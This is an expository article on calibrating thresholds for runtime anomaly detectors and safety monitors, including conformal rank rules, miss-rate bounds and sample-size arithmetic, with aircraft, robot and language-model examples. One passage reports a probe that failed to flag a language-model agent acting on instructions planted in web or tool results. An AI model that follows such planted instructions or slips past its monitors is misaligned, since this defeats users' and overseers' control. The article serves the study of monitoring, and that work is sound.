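# Calibration Sets for Runtime Anomaly Detectors and Safety Monitors

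## Runtime monitors and the data that set their thresholds

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Engineers attach monitors to self-driving cars, robots, factory machinery and language models, especially when the system contains a machine-learned part whose mistakes nobody can list in advance. Most monitors give each input, or each run of the system, an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual cases, and compare it with a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers usually record the system at work, score these recordings, known as the calibration set, and pick a value that gives acceptable results on them. The contents of the calibration set largely determine how often the monitor will raise false alarms and how often it will miss failures.

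### From camera picture to brakes

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft that taxis down a runway using a camera. A neural network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees its nose points off course, and the steering relies on both estimates. The network learned from pictures of clear mornings. In one demonstration, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately became inaccurate, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 simulated runs.

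The monitor that guards against this uses the same camera picture. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The anomaly score is the size of the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures. The autoencoder's training pictures also show only clear mornings, so it rebuilds a rainy runway badly. If the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm that triggers the fallback action, which is to brake the aircraft to a stop. Braking needs only the speed reading, which does not depend on the camera, so the fallback still works when the camera-based estimate fails.

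The designers of a monitor must also define the faults it should detect. Position estimates are never exactly right, so Sinha and colleagues defined a perception fault as a heading estimate off by more than 7 degrees or a centre-line estimate off by more than 1.3 metres. These errors cannot be checked during taxiing because the aircraft's true position is unknown, so the monitor uses a score of how unfamiliar the image looks as an imperfect proxy. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress that some out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data) are harmless, while some familiar-looking inputs still produce errors.

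Stopping suits a taxiing aircraft better than a car on a motorway, where emergency braking can be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control to a human driver is not a safe default either if the situation calls for a fast reaction. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a gentler fallback for cars, which is to switch to a simpler program that finds objects by applying geometric rules to laser-scanner data. They have not yet tested that switch on the road. Every fallback has a deadline, so an alarm that arrives after the aircraft has left the runway counts as a miss. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers write down, for every condition they monitor, the signal, the threshold, the response, the time by which the response must happen and the person or body responsible for resolving the event.

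### Where scores come from, and why they need data

Reconstruction error is one of several sources of scores. Some monitors record how a network's internal units respond to training data, cluster the responses, and score a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds density methods, which estimate how probable the input is under a model of the training data, and methods that use the monitored classifier's own confidence.

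Disagreement between sensors can also signal an anomaly. Aslam and colleagues fixed a poster of a car to a box and drove a Volkswagen ID.3 towards it across a car park. The camera software classified the poster as a truck, while the laser scanner software found no vehicle there. When the poster entered the car's braking zone, the mismatch triggered an emergency stop.

Engineers can also train a classifier on examples of what they want to catch. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their classifier is a probe, a small model that reads a language model's internal activity while that model processes a prompt. If the probe's score passes the threshold, a protective measure can replace the ordinary reply.

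Engineers can sometimes derive a threshold directly when the score is in physical units. The car's tolerance for disagreement came from a hazard analysis, which can be used to determine how many metres of error are too many. A reconstruction error of 0.08 has no comparable physical meaning. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, observe that anomaly detectors are often very good at ranking cases from ordinary to strange, and that practitioners then pick the cut-off by intuition or by looking at a plot. Practitioners who choose a cut-off this way don't know how often the monitor will flag a normal case.

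A monitor can rank cases well and still fail as an alarm at its chosen threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on a language-model agent that had just read a web or tool result containing planted instructions. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. It scored a randomly chosen unsafe attempt above a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Two related monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had wanted at least 40 unsafe cases and considers the test too small to certify anything.

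### Training, calibration and test sets

Engineers use the training set to build the scoring model, the calibration set to set the threshold, and the test set to measure the finished monitor's performance. For the taxiing aircraft, these were 40,000 clear-morning pictures, 100 recorded runs in mixed weather, and 900 more runs in the same mix.

Calibration data are kept separate from training data because an autoencoder tends to reconstruct the pictures it was trained on better than new pictures of the same weather. A threshold computed from training scores would therefore be too low, and harmless new pictures would exceed it. To avoid this, Hennhöfer and colleagues fit the scoring model on one part of the normal data and compute calibration scores only on the rest. The test set must also be separate, because a threshold tuned on the test runs will perform better on them than in service. Kramár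 and colleagues share no prompts between their three sets, and they draw the test prompts from different kinds of traffic to measure how well the threshold transfers. They call the set they use to choose the threshold a validation set, a common name for it in machine learning.

### Other things called calibration

Calibration has a different meaning in metrology. JCGM, the joint committee behind the field's international vocabulary, defines it as relating an instrument's readings to known measurement standards, then using that relation to turn later readings into results. In self-driving cars, the word usually refers to aligning sensors. Engineers look for the rotation and shift that place each laser point on the right spot in the camera image, and heat or vibration can later spoil the alignment. In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect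 when that has happened, using well-aligned recordings into which they had injected artificial errors. Their classifier is itself a runtime monitor, so one can calibrate its threshold too.

Statisticians call predicted probabilities calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency for a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity, and finds a gap of about nine percentage points in one run. Closing that gap would not settle whether to act at 30% or at 60%. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian disorders, first calibrates the model's probabilities and then uses a separate set of patient records to set the cut-offs, which is the step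 that matters for alarms.

### Two errors and one threshold

The false-alarm rate is the share of nominal examples (recorded while the system worked properly) that trigger an alarm. If the aircraft brakes on 3 of 100 healthy runs, the false-alarm rate is 3%. The miss rate is the share of failures that trigger no alarm in time. If 20 runs contain a perception fault and the monitor reacts too late or not at all in 4 of them, the miss rate is 20%.

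Suppose five nominal taxi runs have scores of 10, 14, 27, 41 and 58, and five runs with a fault have scores of 35, 52, 66, 71 and 90.

| Alarm if the score is above | False alarms among 5 nominal runs | Misses among 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| 45 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) |
| 60 | 0 (0%) | 2 (40%) |
| 80 | 0 (0%) | 4 (80%) |

No threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms, because one failure scored lower than two harmless runs. Only a score that better separates failures from harmless runs could do that. Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 is a bad choice because it doubles the misses without reducing false alarms. Between 30 and 60, the choice depends on how much harm each type of error does. A monitor that always raises the alarm would never miss a fault, but Sinha and colleagues dismiss it as useless because the aircraft would never reach its destination.

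Designers weigh false alarms and misses differently. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) computes two thresholds from one set of labelled recordings, one that balances the two errors and one that allows more false alarms to reduce misses. Kramár and colleagues instead give the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, because their monitor screens requests to a public service. *Assured autonomy* (2025) would also consider the delay before detection and the workload of human reviewers.

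A false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with ten checks is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Gao uses this arithmetic to argue that engineers should calibrate on whole tasks when the harm from false alarms is measured per task.

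### From recorded runs to future ones

Thresholds often come from a quantile, the value at or below which a given share of the scores falls. For the five nominal runs above, 41 is the 80% quantile, since four of the five scores are at or below it. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-SignalConsistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) takes a high quantile of the scores from normal door movements and flags any movement that exceeds it. *DANTE* (2026), a search for odd signals in gravitational-wave data, used the 99% quantile of 150,000 segments that had passed a check for anomalies. About 1,500 of those segments therefore lie above the threshold, but this does not guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate on new data.

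Rank-based thresholds rely on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, informally define a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, $(Z_1,\ldots,Z_n)$ has the same joint distribution as $(Z_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,Z_{\sigma(n)})$ for every reordering $\sigma$. Taxi runs are exchangeable if each run's weather is an independent draw from the same mix. The pictures within a single run are not exchangeable, because once the rain starts, all the later pictures show wet conditions.

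Distribution shift is a change in the kinds of input a system meets, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer encounters people in winter coats. For a threshold, the shift that matters is between the calibration set and later operation. Rain is a shift from the aircraft's training pictures, but the 100 calibration runs include bad weather, so the threshold already accounts for it. Those runs might not cover a new airport with different runway markings. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) describes how a fixed threshold for inspecting factory products can fail when the imaging conditions change, even though the products are as sound as before.

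### What a calibration set can lack

In the ten-run example, the highest threshold that catches every recorded failure lies just below 35. Suppose the failure that scored 35 was a slow misting of the lens. If the lens had never misted during recording, the engineers would have set the threshold just below 52. The monitor would still catch the other four failures but miss a misted lens that scores 35. The engineers couldn't detect this problem from the recordings, because the miss rate on them would be zero. A threshold set from nominal runs alone would not have changed, but the engineers would have no way to measure its misses.

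Leaving a harmless condition out of the calibration set has the opposite effect and can make the threshold too low. If the threshold is the highest nominal score, 58, and that score came from an uneventful taxi at dusk, leaving out dusk runs lowers the threshold to 41. The aircraft then brakes on evenings when nothing is wrong. The lower threshold also catches one more of the five failures, so a test without dusk runs would make the poorer calibration set look better.

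Wrong labels can do the most harm. If nobody notices the fault in the run that scored 90, that run enters the set as nominal, the highest nominal score becomes 90, and the monitor misses all five failures. A larger set reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found across nine datasets that such contamination typically pushes the false-alarm rate below its target and reduces detections. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), a 5% share of unrecognised signals in the reference data lowered the actual false-alarm rate to about 0.9%, against a target of 5%. Deleting the highest-scoring examples without checking them removes the dusk runs along with the faults, and Bashari and colleagues show that it can push the false-alarm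 rate above the target.

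## Thresholds set from normal operation alone

The most common way to set a threshold uses only nominal examples and no failures. Nominal examples are easy to record, and if they are exchangeable with future ones, the method has a provable limit on false alarms.

### The rank rule

Engineers first choose the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, $\alpha$. They then take four steps:

1. Collect $n$ nominal examples that played no part in training the scoring model.
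2. Compute the anomaly score of each example.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score at rank $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 examples and a 5% limit, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)=100\times 0.95=95$. The threshold is the 95th lowest score, and four calibration scores lie above it.

The limit on false alarms follows from counting. Put a new nominal example's score together with the $n$ calibration scores, and suppose for now that no two are equal. If the examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold each rank from 1 to $n+1$. It exceeds the threshold only if at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, which means that it holds one of the top $n+1-k$ ranks. Hence

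$$P(\text{false alarm})=\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}=1-\frac{k}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

because $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. In the example, the new score must be among the top five of 100, and the chance of that is exactly 5%. Ties can only lower the chance, since a score equal to the threshold triggers no alarm. The proof works for any score, good or bad, but it fails if conditions change after calibration.

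The formula uses $n+1$ rather than $n$ to count the new example, which matters when recordings are few. The 80% quantile of the five nominal taxi runs was 41, but a sixth run would exceed 41 with probability 2/6, or 33%, rather than the expected 20%. The rank rule gives $\lceil 6\times 0.8\rceil=5$, so the threshold is the highest score, 58, and the probability falls to 1/6. For a 5% limit, the rule gives a rank of 6, but there are only five scores. The engineers would need at least 19 nominal runs.

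### Conformal p-values

Statisticians often express the same comparison as a conformal p-value. This is the share of scores at least as high as the new one, counting the new one itself:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:S_i\ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, $p$ is 3/100. Raising an alarm whenever $p\le\alpha$ is equivalent to the rank rule. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, gives the equivalent formula for scores where low values indicate anomalies, and notes that exchangeability is enough to make it valid. The software package by Hennhöfer and colleagues adds these p-values to existing anomaly detectors, so that detectors with different units share one scale. The chance that an input is normal also depends on how common failures are, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that this chance is 3%.

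When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor screens 10,000 inputs, ten of them faulty, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 500 false alarms and at most ten true ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that engineers can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of alarms that are false to a chosen level $\alpha$. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs in ascending order, finds the largest rank $j$ whose p-value is at most $j\alpha/m$, and flags every input up to that rank. To flag just the ten faults at $\alpha=0.05$, all ten p-values must be at most 0.00005, and a calibration set needs at least 19,999 examples to produce a value that low.

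The result needed a proof because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If that set's scores happen to be low, every new input looks more anomalous than it is. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence does invalidate Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. When both sets are large and there are three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, a Fisher test designed for a 5% error rate has an error rate of 20.5%.

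### One calibration set or the average of many

The rank rule's 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but they have only one. Bates and colleagues describe how much the true false-alarm rate varies from set to set. If the examples are independent and the scores continuous, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$ and $n+1-\ell$. For 99 examples and a 5% limit, this is Beta(5, 95), which has a mean of 5%. About 44% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and one in twenty gives a rate above 9%.

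Larger sets narrow this range, but low targets need many more examples because the spread relative to the target shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. With a 10% target, the true rate has a real chance of exceeding 15% if the set has 100 examples, but is very unlikely to exceed even 12% if it has 1,600. With a 1% target, the true rate could still exceed 1.5% with 1,600 examples.

Engineers who want assurance about their own set can use a tolerance limit, a tool that the statistician Samuel Wilks developed in the 1940s. They choose a confidence level $1-\delta$ and look for a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ with that confidence. The threshold is high enough if sufficiently many calibration scores come from the top share $\alpha$ of normal operation. For independent examples, the number that do so follows a binomial distribution, so the engineers take the lowest rank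 $k$ for which

$$P\{\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\ge n-k+1\}\ge 1-\delta.$$

For 99 examples, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, this gives rank 98 instead of 95. The average false-alarm rate drops to 2%, but the detector may miss more failures at the higher threshold.

### How many examples a low rate requires

The highest threshold that ranking can set is the largest calibration score. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $n$ examples came from the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of normal operation, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, engineers therefore need $0.99^n$ to be below 0.05. This takes at least 299 independent nominal examples, since $0.99^{298}$ is 0.05004 and $0.99^{299}$ is 0.0495.

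| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Examples needed for the average guarantee | Examples needed for 95% confidence | Highest confidence with 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 95.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 77.9% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 | 52.9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 13.9% |

These are bare minimums. With exactly 299 examples, the threshold for the 1% limit is the largest score in the set, so one unrecognised fault could determine it.

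*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* applies this arithmetic to factory inspection with 150 calibration images of defect-free products. At 95% confidence, 150 images cannot support a false-alarm limit below 1.98%, so the experiments used a limit of 10%. For that limit, the tolerance rule sets the threshold at the 142nd lowest score, while the average guarantee would need only the 136th. A threshold at rank 142 has an average false-alarm rate of 9/151, or about 6%. The measured rates were close to this, ranging from 4.8% to 6.8% across nine combinations of detector and imaging method.

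A threshold set from a single calibration set can still produce more false alarms than the limit. On a second dataset of magnetic tiles, the study calibrated two detectors on three random splits each. One of the six thresholds flagged 97 of 786 sound tiles, or 12.3%. The guarantee allows a rate this high in about 3% of calibration sets. It also assumes that the images are independent, and the study warns that images from the same batch, tool state or specimen may not be.

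### Whole runs instead of single frames

This problem is severe for robots and vehicles. Suppose engineers record 20 taxi runs with 500 pictures each. They have 10,000 pictures but only 20 independent samples of the weather, and a single foggy run adds 500 high scores. Entering $n=10{,}000$ into the formulas would make the threshold look far more certain than it is.

The usual remedy is to reduce each run to its highest score. A monitor raises an alarm during a run exactly when that maximum exceeds the threshold, so applying the rank rule to the maxima limits the share of nominal runs with any false alarm. This requires exchangeable runs, but not exchangeable frames within each run. Future runs should also be about as long as the recorded ones, since a longer run has more chances to produce a high score.

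Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used this design for a two-armed robot that a technician steers remotely to handle cables in a data centre. Their model predicts the next camera images and joint readings, and its uncertainty about that prediction is the score. They trained the model only on nominal runs. For each run they scored, they smoothed the scores and kept the maximum. They had 14 more nominal runs for calibration and testing, which they split at random into two groups of seven. They computed a threshold from one group and tested it on the other, repeated this 32 times with new random splits, and averaged the thresholds.

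The target was a false-alarm rate of 15%. On average, the monitor raised no alarm on 87.9% of nominal runs and flagged 95.1% of the nine failures, which were mainly dropped cables. The nominal figure varied by about 17 percentage points between splits, as expected with so few runs. With seven calibration runs, the rank rule would select the highest of the seven maxima, and about a third of such calibration sets would give a true false-alarm rate above 15%.

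Repeating the split makes the result depend less on any one division of the runs, but it adds no new runs. An average of 32 thresholds is also no longer a ranked score, so the proof of the rank rule doesn't apply to it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the observed rates did not always match the target, and they suspect the small sample is the cause. The rank rule should prevent excess false alarms even when scores are meaningless, yet their random baseline, which assigned meaningless scores, flagged about 45% of nominal runs. Poor scores alone therefore can't explain the mismatch.

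A single noisy reading can also determine a run's maximum. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) worked with a robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. They replaced each run's maximum with a high quantile of its scores and applied the rank rule to those quantiles. This guarantees that most new runs of a familiar kind will keep all but a small share of their steps below the threshold. The method suits a system that overrides single risky actions and then lets the task continue. It would suit the taxiing aircraft badly, because one crossing triggers the brakes and an allowance of 1% would permit five crossings in a run of 500 pictures.

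### Thresholds that vary during a run

A constant threshold treats every moment of a task alike, although successful runs often differ more in the middle of a task than at the start. Engineers could apply the rank rule separately at each moment, but Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReAP* that this does not control false alarms over a whole run, because the small chances of a false alarm at each moment add up. They compared the two approaches on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Separate thresholds gave earlier alarms on failed runs, after 15% of the run on average instead of 45%, but lower balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no alarm), at 62% instead of 74%.

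The better alternative calibrates the whole curve of thresholds at once. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, first use 30% of their successful calibration runs to estimate the typical score $\mu_t$ and its spread $\sigma_t$ at each time $t$. For every remaining run, they find the largest deviation from the typical curve,

$$D=\max_t\frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $s_t$ is the run's score at time $t$. They then take a high quantile $h$ of these deviations and set the threshold at time $t$ to $\mu_t+h\sigma_t$. A run reaches this band at some moment exactly when its own $D$ reaches $h$. Each run is again represented by one number, so the rank rule can supply $h$ and its proof applies.

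Park and colleagues also tested whether such a band works on new tasks. They calibrated it on successful runs of seven simulated tasks and applied it to three others, acknowledging that exchangeability then holds only approximately. With OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 85% on the known tasks and 83% on the new ones. With another controller on a second set of simulated tasks, it fell from 86% on known tasks to 71% on new ones. Balanced accuracy combines false alarms and missed failures, so we can't tell from these figures whether the false-alarm limit held.

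The band's advantage over a constant threshold also varied. For a controller called π0, the band raised balanced accuracy on new tasks from 70% to 89%, but for OpenVLA it made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues more cautiously calibrated their monitor for new tasks on successful runs of those tasks, but it still reached only 68% balanced accuracy. This suggests that good calibration cannot make up for scores that transfer poorly.

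Combining detectors also raises the false-alarm rate. The monitor built by Liu and colleagues has one detector for the current camera view and another for the predicted result of the next action, and either can trigger an alarm. They calibrated each for a 15% false-alarm rate. In one test with 75 successful runs, one detector flagged 14 and the other 13, and together they flagged 21 different runs, or 28%. Calibrating each detector at 7.5% would restore the overall 15% limit but would also delay or prevent some correct alarms.

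In practice, $\alpha$ can stop being interpretable as a false-alarm rate. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) calibrated a band on successful demonstrations, but they used the ordinary quantile without the $n+1$ correction and therefore call the level approximate. With $\alpha$ set to 5%, the detector flagged between 0.2% and 3% of nominal time steps, and with $\alpha$ set to 99%, it flagged only 10–15%. Part of the gap arises because $\alpha$ refers to whole runs, and a run with one brief crossing can contain hundreds of unflagged steps. One of their two scores became competitive only when $\alpha$ was between 85% and 99%, which they could discover only by testing on failures.

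### Missed failures

The rank rule limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calculation doesn't use the scores of failures. A monitor that scores inputs at random can satisfy a 5% false-alarm limit while missing 95% of failures.

Real detectors differ almost as widely. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, the nine combinations with false-alarm rates between 4.8% and 6.8% missed between 29% and 91% of small defects. One of the best detectors ranked a random defective image above a random defect-free one about 97% of the time, but it caught between 45.5% and 87.9% of small defects, depending on which defect-free images the researchers used to build and calibrate it. An engineer with only defect-free images could not have told these cases apart.

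The main argument for the method is that engineers seldom have enough failures to do better. Ward and colleagues had 97 nominal runs and nine failures. The recorded failures may also be unrepresentative. Seo and colleagues point out that a Jenga tower can fall in far more ways than any training set contains, and Rolland and colleagues consider a complete list of failures infeasible for robots in open environments. A threshold computed from nominal runs doesn't depend on which failures were recorded, so a fault that nobody foresaw will still trigger an alarm if its score is high enough.

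This defence applies to the threshold, and engineers can still use recorded failures to build a better score. Seo et al. compared several safety filters on a simulated robot pulling the middle block from a stack of three. Without a filter, the robot failed in 41% of trials. A filter built only from successful runs reduced this to 28%, and one that recognised known failures but ignored unfamiliar situations reduced it to 30%. Combining both kinds of information reduced failures to 20%, although the robot then ran out of time in 8% of trials instead of 1%. Park et al. and Liu et al. also train their scoring models on both failed and successful runs, then calibrate on separate successful runs. Training on failures helps the score separate bad runs from good ones, and the false-alarm limit remains valid as long as the successful runs are exchangeable with future ones.

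## Thresholds set from recorded failures

Engineers who worry most about missed failures can instead apply the rank rule to the scores of known failures, placing the threshold so that few of those scores fall below it. This limits the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. A program predicts where the surrounding cars will be, and a shorter predicted distance gives a higher anomaly score. The threshold depends only on the scores of dangerous recorded situations, in which another car actually came closer than a set limit.

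### Ranking the failures

Suppose engineers have $m$ recorded failures. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold just below the score at rank $j$. The monitor misses a new failure only if its score takes one of the lowest $j$ of the $m+1$ places in the ranking. If recorded and future failures are exchangeable, the counting argument used for nominal runs gives

$$P(\text{miss})=\frac{j}{m+1}.$$

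The engineers pick the largest $j$ that keeps this probability below their limit. With 50 failures and a 5% limit, $j$ is 2, and the chance of a miss is 2/51, or 3.9%. The lowest score among the five faulty taxi runs is 35. A threshold just below 35 catches all five, but a sixth fault would score below 35 with probability 1/6, or 17%. With only five failures, the engineers can't guarantee a lower miss rate unless the monitor sometimes raises alarms regardless of the score.

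Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, calibrating with 50 to 70 dangerous examples and averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data. The miss rate stayed within its limit, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. A second test used a robot that picks up objects, with a neural network's predicted chance of success as the score. Raising the limit on missed failures from 5% to 10% reduced false alarms from 11% to 4%.

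The limit on misses holds for any score, just as the limit on false alarms does in the nominal method. When Luo and colleagues replaced the robot's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. Engineers can't detect this problem from recorded failures alone, so they also need nominal examples to find out whether the monitor is usable.

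The number of safe examples doesn't matter, because they aren't used to set the threshold. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by deleting safe examples from the calibration data, so that dangerous ones were overrepresented. Performance stayed about the same. Engineers can therefore calibrate on data in which dangerous situations are far more common than in service, provided that the different kinds of danger appear in their usual proportions.

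### The first bad moment of each run

As with nominal runs, the pictures within one faulty run are not independent, so each run should count only once. Sinha and colleagues adapted the method to whole runs in four steps:

1. Define the largest tolerable perception error, such as the taxiing aircraft's limits on heading and centre-line error.
2. In each recorded run, find the first moment when the error exceeds this limit. Ignore runs that have no such moment.
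3. Keep the anomaly score at that moment. The scores kept from all the faulty runs form the set $A$, which has $|A|$ members.
4. During operation, rank each new score $a$ among those in $A$ by computing

$$q=\frac{\#\{\text{scores in }A\text{ above }a\}+1}{|A|+1},$$

and raise an alarm if $q\le 1-\delta$, where $\delta$ sets the tolerance for misses.

With 50 recorded faults and $\delta=3\%$, a score below 49 of them gives $q=50/51$, or 0.98, and raises no alarm. A score below only 48 gives $q=49/51$, or 0.96, and triggers one. The rule is therefore equivalent to a fixed threshold at the second-lowest recorded score.

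Each run contributes one score, taken at its first fault. If the runs are independent, so are these scores, even if the images within a run are strongly dependent. The rest of the run is unnecessary because an alarm is timely if it comes at or before the first fault. The chance of a miss is therefore at most the chance of no alarm at the first fault, and may be lower because the monitor may raise an alarm earlier.

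### What the bound contains

Sinha and colleagues prove that, when a fault occurs,

$$P(\text{miss})\le \delta+\frac{1}{|A|+1}+\mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

The first term is the tolerance the engineers choose. The second is a rounding error, which arises because a threshold can only move from one recorded failure to the next. It is about 2 percentage points with 50 failures and 1 point with 100.

The third term is the total variation distance between two distributions, $P$ and $P'$. $P$ describes the system's state, its estimate and its score at the first fault in calibration runs. $P'$ describes the same quantities in deployment, for runs that no earlier alarm has interrupted. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ assign to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With 50 failures and $\delta=3\%$, a distance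 of 0.1 raises the bound from 5% to 15%.

Engineers can choose $\delta$ and record more failures, but they usually can't calculate the third term. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. This term is at least 0.1, for example, if a type of fault missing from $A$ makes up a tenth of the faults in service. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports this kind of mismatch in robots that follow written instructions, where warnings can come late or not at all when the scene or the wording differs from that in the calibration runs.

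### How many failures a useful monitor needs

If calibration and deployment match, the third term is zero. To keep the total miss rate within $\delta$, engineers then run the rule with the smaller value $\delta'=\delta-1/(|A|+1)$. This value must be positive, which requires

$$|A|>\frac{1}{\delta}-1.$$

A 5% limit therefore needs at least 20 recorded failures, and a 1% limit needs at least 100. With fewer, the rule raises an alarm at every step. Simple ranking would need only 19 or 99, since one place in 20 is exactly 5%, but Sinha and colleagues' rule needs one more because of how it rounds.

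No ranking rule can avoid this requirement. Luo and colleagues prove that any warning system that relies only on the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(m+1)\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the number of recorded failures and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on misses. With nine failures and a 5% limit, such a system must raise an alarm in at least half of all nominal cases. The best one raises an alarm at random half the time and otherwise uses the lowest of the nine scores as its threshold.

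In practice, Luo and colleagues found that about 30 dangerous examples were enough for a 5% limit. The same rule of thumb gives about 150 for a 1% limit. With 20 to 39 failures, however, the 5% threshold is the lowest score among them, so one harmless run mislabelled as a failure could lower it and cause many false alarms.

The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 20 independent failures, about 36% of sets give a true miss rate above 5%, and 12% give one above 10%. Luo and colleagues estimate that the number of failures needed to be confident in the limit for one particular set is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their formula gives about 600 for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, but it relies on an inequality that is loose for rare events. The binomial calculation for nominal runs also applies to failures, so the minimums are again 59 for a 5% limit and 299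 for a 1% limit.

Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. They looked for clustering in a second set of driving data and considered the variation in miss rates between splits reassuringly low. But for a 4% target, the variance they report corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, larger than the target. Small numbers of failures could explain much of this variation without any clustering.

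### The aircraft-taxiing experiment

Collecting 20 or 100 failures can be dangerous. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives cost and safety as reasons to avoid methods that need many failed robot runs. Although Sinha and colleagues worked in a flight simulator, their procedure still kept the aircraft on the runway while they recorded its faults.

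A ground-truth supervisor, a program with access to the aircraft's true position, compared that position with the network's estimate at every step and braked the aircraft as soon as the error exceeded the limit. Only the score at that moment is used, so stopping there loses no data needed for calibration. Outside a simulator, such a supervisor would need a second, more reliable way to measure position.

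Braking at the first fault was safe because the controller repeatedly planned five seconds ahead and took only actions from which the aircraft could still stop on the runway using the speed reading alone. Sinha and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the controller and the size of disturbances, the aircraft cannot leave the runway during data collection.

The supervisor also helps remove the third term of the bound. Until the first alarm, a deployed aircraft behaves as it would under the supervisor, because the same controller is steering it. Sinha and colleagues show that the term disappears if the mix of weather also stays the same. They can then turn the limit on misses into a limit on the chance of leaving the runway.

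The networks were trained only on clear mornings. The researchers recorded the 100 calibration runs under the supervisor and tested the finished monitor on 900 more. Each run had a one-in-three chance of degraded vision from causes such as darkness, motion blur, rain or snow. The degradation began 13 to 19 seconds into the run, built up over five seconds, and ranged from barely visible to almost completely blocking the view.

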